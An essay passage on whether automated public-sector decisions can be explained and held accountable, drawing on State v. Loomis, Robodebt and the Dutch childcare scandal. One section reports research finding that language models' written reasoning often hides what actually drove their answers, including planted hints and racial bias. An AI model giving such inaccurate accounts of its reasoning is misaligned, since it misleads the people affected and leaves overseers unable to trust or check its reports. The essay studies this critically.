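In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a risk score whose method was secret. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. His sentencing report contained COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the trial judge referred to them when sentencing him to prison. Loomis objected that he could not test the scores because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated how it weighted the factors as a trade secret.

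The court rejected his challenge. It reasoned that he could check his own questionnaire answers and the public records that went into the scores, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from relying on the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required sentencing reports to warn them that the method is secret and that the scores describe groups of offenders. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had struggled to find out from the lawyers how COMPAS worked.

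Checking the inputs left Loomis in much the same position as the claimant with the 0.82. He could correct a mistaken arrest record, but he couldn't find out whether the formula gave his age too much weight. Publishing the formula would have let him argue about that, but the score would still have been a prediction about people like him rather than a reason specific to him.

### The person affected and the public

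Lazar argues for publicity by imagining a state that uses its power well, within limits and with permission, but whose citizens have no way to find this out. He thinks such a state would still fail his standards of procedure and authority. Citizens cannot restrain officials whose conduct they cannot see. They also lack an equal relationship with those officials, because social relations partly consist in how people understand them. In his view, someone who cannot tell whether others treat her as an equal does not have an equal relationship with them.

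Lazar makes a similar point about authorisation. In his example, a town appoints 1,000 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. The stranger may be a constable but cannot prove it, so Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey. The example shows that officials must be able to prove their authority, but not that they must give reasons for how they use it. Lazar bases that further duty on the fact that officials act in citizens' name and with their resources. He compares a community that follows models nobody understands to a person who lives by horoscopes and happens to do well. Both get good results, but neither is fully self-governing.

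Lazar thinks officials owe these explanations mainly to the political community. The agency doesn't have to write a personal explanation for every claimant, as long as it could show a reasonably competent citizen how it makes its decisions. Where openness would endanger security or help people cheat, the agency can explain itself to the public's representatives instead.

By contrast, *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from the person affected. Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their interests to those in charge, plan their lives around the rules and get mistakes corrected. The interest is especially strong in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. It contributed to decisions to fire some teachers,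 who could find nobody to explain why.

Vredenburgh defends a right to know the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, and what people generally have to do to satisfy them. It does not extend to code or to an official's private thoughts. Since many people could not use this information without help, she adds a right to free expert assistance. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document was missing. If a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something a person is entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out any procedure so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply.

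Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated demands for repayment of benefits, supports her view that a general rule is often enough. The system calculated debts as if people had earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Once campaigners publicised this, people with seasonal or irregular work could challenge their debts without learning more about how the system had handled their own files.

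An agency could meet Lazar's main requirement but fail Vredenburgh's by briefing a parliamentary committee thoroughly while sending claimants demands without explanation. It could also write every claimant an excellent letter while concealing that it checks people with irregular hours five times as often as everyone else, a pattern no claimant could discover from her own letter. The agency therefore needs to explain each demand to the claimant who receives it and tell the public how it chooses whom to check.

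Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that both accounts miss something political. She asks officials to justify a system as a whole, including what they set it to achieve, which errors they preferred to risk, and who gained or lost. Her clearest case is the algorithm that set grades in 2020 after A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, were cancelled. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Knowing how to get a better prediction would not have helped them. The public could judge the system because it learned that officials had tied grades to each school's past results to prevent grade inflation. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts.

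Pamuk says this algorithm would have passed Lazar's tests, because it had proper authorisation, followed rules and did not discriminate on legally protected grounds. That may be unfair to Lazar, who also requires officials to treat like cases alike. A strong student marked down because of earlier pupils' results has good grounds to complain that this requirement was not met. But Pamuk is right that lawyers and technical experts cannot settle how much unfairness to individuals is acceptable to keep grades stable.

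She also warns against counterfactual explanation, a popular technique that tells people what they would have to change to get a different result. A parent under investigation might learn that moving house would lower a child-protection score. This information is useful, but a parent who fears losing a child has little choice except to move, and the explanation gives them no way to challenge the rule itself. The state gains influence over how the family lives.

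All these proposals treat reasons as something officials give after deciding. Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, looks at how officials decide. She sees a public administration as a community of practice, whose members learn from, criticise and adjust to one another and elected representatives, partly through unwritten practical knowledge. She thinks these exchanges let unelected officials follow the public's varied and changing view of its own interests. A machine-learning model does not take part in them, so relying on it makes decisions less public, even if it is unbiased and easy to understand.

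Her argument is valuable because it would still apply if technical fixes solved bias and opacity. How much it proves depends on the office. A model could displace something important in a team that discusses hard cases and reports problems to the ministry. It would displace little of that practice in an office where each official has two minutes per file and never discusses it with a colleague.

### Could a government be legitimate if citizens cannot tell?

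In *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, Brinkmann (2023) denies that people of average mental capacities must always be able to find out whether power over them is legitimate. He describes a talented working-class student of colour at a prejudiced elite college. Tutors give him less support, classmates exclude him, and he eventually leaves. The tutors, the classmates and the student all conclude that he lacked ability. The student has suffered an injustice that the people involved, perhaps including him, could not recognise.

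Brinkmann thinks the same can happen to whole societies. Many past societies rested on slavery or other grave injustices that some of their members could not see as unjust. If extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, as most theorists accept, then illegitimacy can be hidden too. He adds that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise institutions, which themselves shape what people are able to notice. A standard that everyone could always apply would therefore be useless against the deepest faults.

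This is a good argument against the claim that citizens can always tell whether their government is legitimate, but a much weaker excuse for an agency that keeps its reasons secret. His main examples involve wrongs that people failed to see, and secrecy would make such wrongs harder to find. The claimant also wants to know only which rule the agency applied, to which facts, and on whose authority, which is far less than a verdict on the whole political order. Officials can tell her that even in a society that fails to recognize some of its own injustices.

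Brinkmann considers the weaker view that legitimacy should be as visible as possible. He objects that this turns a strict requirement into one aim among others, and that it would favour crude theories of legitimacy merely because they are easy to apply. Requiring officials to disclose the rules they use would not favour crude theories, because it doesn't determine which theory of legitimacy to choose. But Brinkmann's argument does require conceding that an agency that hides its reasons may wrong the claimant without the government losing its right to rule. As he notes, this also helps instrumentalists, because critics have often objected that citizens could not tell when an instrumentalist government was legitimate.

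### Are human officials any easier to understand?

Another objection is that people demand from machines reasons that they have never really obtained from officials. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that the brain is largely a black box too. Lenders form impressions of applicants within seconds. Judges sometimes settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to support it. People misidentify their own motives and sincerely give explanations they made up afterwards. Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who suggest that algorithms seem especially mysterious partly because people overestimate how well they understand human decisions.

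Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but oppose a right to see a system's internal workings, because people don't expect officials to explain their decisions in terms of brain activity. The reasons people ordinarily give for their decisions mention beliefs and aims and leave out most of the causes, but they serve well enough. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wanted to bar AI systems that substantially affect someone's life unless they could provide a full and satisfactory explanation of their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues feared that this standard would keep useful systems out of the areas where people had most to gain from them.

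Lazar replies that public explanations have never depended on reading minds. An official can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she gave and who authorised her to decide. The political philosopher Jocelyn Maclure similarly objects that comparing one brain with one neural network leaves out the institutions in which people reason. An official who privately dislikes a claimant still has to cite a rule and a fact that a supervisor or tribunal can check. Stating her reason also commits her in later cases, so if she excuses one late wage payment, the next claimant can ask for the same treatment.

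*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* points out that people already know many of the social norms that shape human decisions, which also helps them understand those decisions. A claimant can guess how a monthly savings target affects an official's judgement, but she has no such background knowledge of a neural network.

Software, though, has the advantage that an auditor can run the same file through it twice, changing only the surname, and see whether the result changes. This test doesn't work on an official, who will remember the file. It is therefore reasonable to demand different evidence from people and machines, and perhaps more from machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation in *Algorithmic and human decision making*.

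Muralidharan and Savulescu conclude instead that people who want to challenge decisions need algorithms whose results can be justified more than they need transparent ones. A justification would be more useful to the claimant than a list of model weights, but on its own it may show only that some good reason for the demand exists. Lazar points out that such a justification doesn't explain how the agency reached its decision. If the claimant does owe 3,200 euros but the agency found her by searching her private messages, a sound calculation of the debt would not answer her complaint about the search.

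The double-standard objection therefore defeats the demand to see how an AI system works internally, but citizens can still demand the rule and the fact behind a decision, an honest record of the procedure, and a person who vouches for all of them.

### Reasons written by a machine

Beckman and his co-authors worried about systems that produced categories and scores. A language model appears to provide what those systems lacked. It can read the claimant's file, find the right section of the statute, quote the payroll entry and write the better of the two letters in a few seconds.

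Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation in terms of reasons will often be enough to assess an automated decision, provided it tracks the system's behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing part of the input and checking whether the stated reasoning reflects the change.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tests whether the reasoning a model writes before answering reveals what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per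 cent. In the other cases, the reasoning generally gave different grounds for the answer.

Other tests produced very different figures. Also in 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without planted hints, asking whether one thing was larger or later than another and then reversing the question. Some models answered yes to both versions and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. In August 2025, the evaluation organisation METR repeated the hint experiment with clues so complicated that models had to work through them in writing. The models' written reasoning then almost always revealed that they had used the clue.

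These models are no longer current, so the percentages are a poor guide to the systems agencies can buy now. The difference between easy and hard clues is more informative. A complicated calculation of arrears will probably show up in the written reasoning, because the model needs the text to do the calculation. A surname or a "high risk" label at the top of the file can influence the answer without any written working. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a similar effect in 2025 when they tested language models on job applications. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between racial or gender groups when they added realistic details about the employer. Models could also infer race from cues such as the college an applicant had attended, and the resulting bias did not show in their written reasoning.

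A letter to a claimant is further removed from the basis of the decision than the reasoning in these experiments. The model writes it after reaching a recommendation, and an instruction to justify that recommendation does not require it to mention anything awkward. As Vredenburgh warns, a false explanation is useless or harmful to claimants who rely on it, because they correct the wrong thing or fail to challenge the right one.

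An official may still be able to adopt such a letter as her own. Ministers sign letters that civil servants draft, and judges use drafts by their clerks. The signature is honest if the official has checked the facts and the rule, finds them sufficient for the decision, and could defend the decision under questioning without going back to the author. She has then acted on the reason in the letter, whatever produced the model's recommendation. If she signs without checking, the letter may give a reason that influenced neither her decision nor the software's recommendation. In that case, the claimant has received a false account of why the agency made its decision, even if a tribunal would find the rule and the facts correct.

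Checking each letter for accuracy may not reveal discrimination in how a model selects people. Benefit rules are so complicated that many files contain a small irregularity. Suppose a model recommends action against people with foreign surnames more often than against others, and every file it picks contains a genuine irregularity. An honest official could read each draft, confirm that it is correct and sign it. To find the discrimination, the agency would have to run matched files that differ only in the surname through the model, and compare the people it pursues with those whose similar mistakes it ignores. It owes the results to the public as well as to the claimants, and it should tell each claimant that software selected her file.

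## Who answers when an automated system causes harm?

Suppose the claimant in the housing-benefit case appeals and wins. The tribunal accepts that her employer paid two months' wages together and cancels the 3,200-euro demand. But by then the agency has been deducting money for five months, she has fallen behind on her rent, and her landlord has ended the lease. Under the argument's third premise, someone must answer for this, but each person who played a part can point to someone else. The official who confirmed the demand had two minutes for the file. Her manager set that pace to meet a target from the ministry. A contractor wrote the code that treats pay as earned in the month it arrives, working from a specification that didn't mention late wages. The minister approved the system after reading a two-page summary.

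### Many hands, learning machines and crumple zones

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected two common solutions. Blaming whoever is at the top is simple, but the minister may have had no way of knowing about the late wages. Blaming the whole organisation gives no individual much reason to behave differently.

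He preferred to examine what each person contributed, what they knew and how free they were to act otherwise. An official cannot excuse herself by saying that a colleague would have signed if she had refused. Ignorance excuses her only if nobody could reasonably have expected her to find out. Several people can each be seriously to blame for the same harm, so involving more people does not necessarily reduce anyone's share of the blame.

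Thompson's approach assumes that somebody in the chain could have known what would happen. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines may break this assumption. People normally blame the operator for misusing a machine and the manufacturer for building it badly, because both can predict and control how it behaves. A machine that keeps learning in use follows rules that neither of them wrote or can foresee. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for what it does. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

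Matthias's argument is too pessimistic about most systems that public bodies use. An agency that sends demands based on a risk score can predict roughly how many will be wrong, though not which ones, and it accepts those errors when it sends the demands. The argument is stronger for behaviour that careful testing did not reveal, such as an AI agent with access to the payroll register doing something nobody had imagined. Even then, the people who gave it that access may have had good reason to expect surprises.

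The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), where a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame and so protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The designers had not provided for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame, since investigators had found that she was streaming a television programme on her phone, but she had the least influence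 over how the car worked.

The official who confirmed the housing-benefit demand is in a similar position. If the agency disciplines her for carelessness, it will appear to have held someone responsible, and the two-minute limit and the faulty code may both remain in place.

### Blame, answers and repair

When people ask who is responsible, they may mean who is to blame, who has a duty to answer or who has a duty to repair. Blame is a judgement that someone did wrong and could have acted differently. A duty to answer is accountability to a forum, in Bovens's sense. A duty to repair requires someone to refund the money, compensate for the harm and correct the same mistake in other people's files.

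If a new minister takes office the week after the claimant loses her home, nobody can fairly blame the minister for the decision, because she had no part in it. Parliament can still summon her because she now has power over the system. She has to find out what went wrong, explain it, and make sure the agency pays the claimant back. If she learns about the fault and leaves the system running, she becomes blameworthy as well.

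The law already separates the duty to repair harm from fault. An employer usually has to compensate people its employees injure in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A government can likewise owe compensation for machine behaviour that nobody could have foreseen. The responsibility gap that Matthias describes is therefore mainly a gap in blame, and a government can still require somebody to answer for the harm and repair it.

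These duties do not replace blame, though. Claimants help fund their own compensation through taxes, and an agency that can always pay from its budget may have little reason to change. The duty to answer can also fall on the wrong person. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) gives the example of a recruitment officer whose managers press her to use software that rates applicants. She lacks proper training and does not know that the software is unsuitable for the post. She can truthfully explain that it seemed the fairest method in the time she had. A rejected applicant has no reason to be satisfied with this answer, but may have no right to question her managers or the company that made the software. The paper adds that such problems can arise whenever people delegate tasks to computers, even if the programmers fully understand the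 software's rules.

### Are responsibility gaps a design choice?

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues, in response to Matthias, that institutions create these gaps and can avoid them. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who work on digital government at the Hertie School in Berlin, use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people overlook because they have treated something as responsible that cannot be. An agency would have created one if its staff told the claimant that "the system" had made a mistake, retrained the model and considered the matter closed. Whether this happens depends on what records people decide to keep, what they demand from suppliers and whom they give the power to stop the software. Schmitz and Bryson want it to be obvious that anyone who designs an institution with an ethics sink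 has been negligent.

Schmitz and Bryson base their case for excluding machines from responsibility on how bureaucracies control people. Officials have considerable power, and institutions keep them to their duties partly through rewards and penalties. An official cares about her income, rank, reputation and liberty, and she cannot decide to stop caring. Engineers can train an AI system to respond to penalties too, but its operators can just as easily remove that response, erase its memory of the penalty or replace the system. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders suggested in 2004 that people could censure a harmful artificial agent by modifying, isolating or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson consider this ordinary security work, and compare calling it responsibility to treating a swatted fly as a moral agent.

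This argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious or feel pain, which its proponents regard as an unsettled and largely irrelevant question. It also does not assume that machines are incompetent, so it could still apply to a system that outperformed every official in the agency.

Penalties can still matter when engineers could correct a machine in an afternoon, because someone has to notice the fault and want to correct it, and those people may have reasons to leave it alone. A sceptic could reply that penalties are a crude way to change people, whom nobody can reprogram, and seem pointless for a machine. That may be true of the machine itself, since fining it would not help unless the fine cost its owner money, just as fines on companies work by affecting people who care about the money.

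Someone might also build a system with lasting aims that its operators could not alter, so that it really had something to lose. Schmitz and Bryson doubt that a government should employ it. Officials can keep one another in check because they have roughly similar powers and motives, whereas software can operate on a vastly different scale. Also, the harder the system is to rewrite, the better it meets their condition for responsibility, but the more dangerous it is to give it public power. This gives a government good reason not to rely on such a system, though it does not prove their claim that no digital system could ever be a responsible agent.

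One proposed framework has three requirements. The agency must maintain clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. Someone accountable to elected officials, directly or through others, must be responsible for each system, supplier and consultant. For the accountability to be just, that person must have discretion as well as something to lose, unlike a person in a moral crumple zone, who can be blamed but has no discretion.

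The second requirement is that people can verify whether the system works correctly, even if they do not understand its internal mechanism. If software marks where two documents conflict, an official can check the result by reading both. Schmitz and Bryson think such checks will always be possible in government as long as laws and decisions remain in a form people can read.

Under the third requirement, an agency may introduce AI only if it damages neither purpose of a bureaucracy. One is to carry out legislation faithfully. The other, which Schmitz and Bryson call stewardship, is to preserve the state's ability to serve the public over the long term. A system could carry out new laws very quickly but leave the agency with too few experienced people to handle a crisis. Schmitz and Bryson think most agencies do both jobs poorly enough that they could improve at one without harming the other.

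Schmitz and Bryson describe AI as the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an institution, increasing what it can do while people choose its direction. Their requirement to verify is the hardest to meet. An official can check a marked passage because she could have done the task herself, but a readable letter may hide a biased method of selecting claimants, and nobody can review every step of an agent that handles thousands of files. Schmitz and Bryson accept verification within a set range of certainty, so testing samples of cases might be enough. They also require lines of accountability, but an institution can have these on paper while the people along them avoid answering.

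### Should some gaps stay open?

The philosopher John Danaher defends leaving some responsibility gaps open in "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022). Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel guilty for years. People sometimes cope by pretending that one option was obviously right, or by passing the decision and its burden to someone else. Danaher suggests that delegating the decision to a machine could reduce the total burden, since the machine does not suffer from making it. He accepts that delegation has drawbacks and would not suit every tragic choice.

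Danaher warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap". When a robot causes harm, people still want to punish someone and may settle on a scapegoat, so it can be fairer to blame no one.

A housing office faces a tragic choice when it has one wheelchair-accessible flat and two families who urgently need it. An official who makes this choice every week may burn out or stop caring, and a scoring system could spare her some of that. But someone chose how the system weighs each factor, and the family that loses can still ask why time on the waiting list counted for more than medical need. Someone also decided how many accessible flats to build. If the software makes the weekly choice painless, officials may have less reason to complain about the shortage.

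The claimant either owed the money or did not, and the agency could have found out by asking her employer, so deciding whether she did was not a tragic choice. Danaher gives a good reason not to search for a culprit after every painful decision, but the agency would still have to answer to her and repair the harm.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. The law based most working-age benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, instead averaged the income in tax records, often over a full year.

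Suppose a man earns 26,000 dollars in 13 fortnights, or 2,000 dollars in each. He then loses his job and spends the year's other 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly declaring that he has no earnings, so he owes nothing. The program divides the 26,000 dollars by 26 and assigns him 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those in which he earned nothing. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. The program calculates that he should have received 100 dollars a fortnight instead of 500, which creates a false debt of 5,200 dollars over 13 fortnights. The scheme commonly added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to 5,720 dollars.

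The tax records in this example are accurate. Averaging would give the right answer for someone whose pay never changed, but many people claim benefits because their income has stopped or become irregular. In its first letters, the department asked people to go online and confirm their employer and total earnings. The man could truthfully confirm the 26,000 dollars without being warned that the department would use his answer to calculate a debt.

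According to the Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Staff examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Robodebt was meant to remove most of this work because the expected savings depended on doing so. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files it had once reviewed in a year.

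If someone did not respond, the program averaged their income and raised a debt. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. Many letters went to former claimants at old addresses, and some people first heard about their debt from a debt collector. By late January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

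The department no longer had to prove that a debt existed, and recipients had to disprove it with payslips that could be five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) describe people having to "prosecute their innocence". The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

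Justice Jonathan Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at no less than 1.763 billion dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives a higher count of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. Some people did owe money, and the settlement has a category for those whose correctly calculated debt was at least as much as they had paid. The government still had no right to demand that money on the basis of averaging alone.

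### What officials and ministers knew

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. The department's policy staff also pointed out that averaging could produce incorrect debts. In February 2015, a written briefing told two ministers that the law would need to change. One of them, Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that officials should develop the proposal and consider the necessary legal changes.

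By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

Within months of the full launch, newspapers were reporting obviously false debts and a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services gave him a new internal legal opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When he asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely told him that the scheme had since changed to address the concerns in it. He reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then used his report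 to answer their critics.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed benefit decisions, set aside a number of debts because averaging income could not prove them. Human Services could have appealed or stopped averaging, but instead it corrected the individual cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made it easier for the department to ignore them.

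In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging tax data to establish debts was not permissible. The department did not act on the draft or have it finalised. Officials asked the Solicitor-General for advice only after a recipient had taken the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In September he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped relying on such data alone.

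### Who answered for Robodebt

The government accepted a duty to repair before any inquiry had settled who was to blame. In 2020 it announced it would refund or cancel the averaged debts. It then paid about 112 million dollars to settle a class action. Documents that later became public suggested officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Claimants sought to reopen the settlement, and in June 2026 Beach approved another worth up to 548.5 million dollars, including 475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government above 2.4 billion dollars. Most of that total is debts the government refunded or wrote off.

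Many claimants can either take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says individual payments should begin in mid-2028, almost nine years after the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

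Because the case was settled, no trial decided whether particular officials had deliberately or recklessly misused their powers. Beach thought it would have been much easier to show the government was liable for its officials' conduct, because they had been doing their jobs and ministers had approved the scheme. The problem of many hands made individual guilt difficult to establish, but it would have been a weak defence for the state.

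A full public account came only after the government lost the 2022 election and its successor set up a Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to demand documents and testimony. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. In her 2023 report, she called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis.

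Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison knew that the scheme still used averaging and had recently read that this would require new legislation, but he did not ask why legislation was no longer considered necessary. The government's Cabinet handbook made ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of advice submitted in their name. Holmes also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Both men rejected the findings against them.

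In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times between them. Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Curtis reports its stated reasons in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*: it could not impose sanctions itself, and the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct. The anti-corruption commission's independent inspector then criticised how its head, who knew one of the six, had handled his conflict of interest. The anti-corruption commission opened an investigation in April 2025 without his involvement.

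In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence, and criminal courts could not use key admissions from its investigation.

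Morrison was among the four it cleared. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission saw shortcomings in the departments as the reason he did not realise that the advice was misleading. Holmes had expected him to question it himself. The two inquiries can both be right, because a minister can fail in a duty to check without being corrupt. But Holmes put more weight on the minister's own duty to check than the commission did, and that difference matters for any minister who relies on a summary of a complicated system.

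### Was automation to blame?

Robodebt is poor evidence for the responsibility gap that Matthias described. The program used a rule that anyone could reproduce with a calculator, and lawyers identified the problem before the department sent any demands. Identifiable people chose the rule, concealed it from Cabinet and defended it after others showed it was wrong. Investigators needed years to establish what each of them had done because the evidence was scattered and some officials had been dishonest, not because a machine had behaved unpredictably.

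Much of this was ordinary political failure. Ministers wanted savings, officials wanted to please them, and people on benefits had little power to resist. Carney cites a 2025 article by Paul Henman that describes Robodebt in its title as "not a techno-failure" and criticises an overly responsive public service culture. A government could have ordered thousands of clerks to average incomes by hand. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still averaged incomes from the same tax data when people did not respond.

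Automation nevertheless increased the harm the rule could do. Holmes's report calls the removal of "the human element" a "key factor in the harm", according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. At the old pace of 20,000 a year, reviews would have taken more than 20 years to reach 433,000 people, and the courts would have had time to intervene. Under the earlier procedure, an officer would also have had to ask an employer for dates before raising a debt, and would often have discovered the mistake. The automated program could raise a debt when someone simply didn't reply, at almost no cost to the department.

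Robodebt supports Schmitz and Bryson's claim that institutions create ethics sinks. Officials chose to omit the telephone number, leave legal advice in draft and ignore tribunal rulings. The case also shows a problem with relying on people because they respond to penalties. The officials responded to incentives, but ministers pressed them every day to deliver savings, while any penalty for ignoring the law was distant and uncertain. Engineers could have switched off the averaging rule almost immediately in early 2017, but those who could order this kept it running for almost three more years.

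The case suggests that people need to be answerable for an automated system if anyone is to establish what went wrong and correct it. It does not show that naming a responsible person prevents harm, since ministers and department heads were formally responsible throughout. Establishing and correcting what went wrong still took a change of government, because the Ombudsman had relied on false information and the tribunal could correct only the cases that came before it. Australia has since changed some of its review procedures, but Carney argues that the reforms do more to help individuals who appeal than to prevent another faulty system.

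A learned model would have made the investigation harder. Holmes could compare the averaging rule with the statute and find the memo in which lawyers had done the same. If the department had used a model that predicted debts from thousands of past files, as the Dutch tax authority used a learned risk score in its childcare benefits scandal, lawyers might have had no unlawful rule to notice in advance. Investigators would have had to ask what tests the department ran, who saw the results and who decided that the errors were acceptable. If nobody had tested the model, the people who launched it would have had to answer first.

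## Does a human reviewer make an AI-assisted decision accountable?

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to pick out childcare benefit applications for review. A member of staff then examined each one and made the decision. The authority still falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The argument's fourth premise is that putting a person in charge makes a decision accountable only if that person has real control over it, and the Dutch reviewers had very little.

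### How the Dutch model chose families to check

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96 per cent if their income is low. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends, so parents may have to repay money even if they have done nothing wrong.

Staff in the authority's benefits department built the model in 2013. They trained it on thousands of old applications that reviewers had found to be correct or incorrect, and it learned which features tended to go with mistakes. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, described the monthly routine in a letter to parliament. Before each payment date, the model gave every draft award a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than nine in ten applications scored below 0.2.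 The score depended on income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, and the distance between home and nursery, among other things. The department sent the highest-scoring files to its reviewers and set the number according to how many they had time to handle.

The department withheld payment on a new application until a reviewer had dealt with it, which sometimes took months. Parents already receiving the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested.

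Reviewers did not see the score or the reason for the selection. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong. A reviewer could therefore tell a parent that a signature was missing from the nursery contract, but not why the department had selected her application.

Hiding the score prevented reviewers from deferring to it. But being asked to check a file may lead a reviewer to expect a mistake in it. Because reviewers did not know why a file had reached them, they also could not tell whether the model was selecting some groups of families more often than others. The model was then trained on their verdicts. If a strict reviewer marked an application as incorrect because of one missing document, the model learned to rate similar applications as riskier. Over the years reviewers also assessed some randomly chosen applications,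 which would have weakened this effect without removing it.

### The part nationality played

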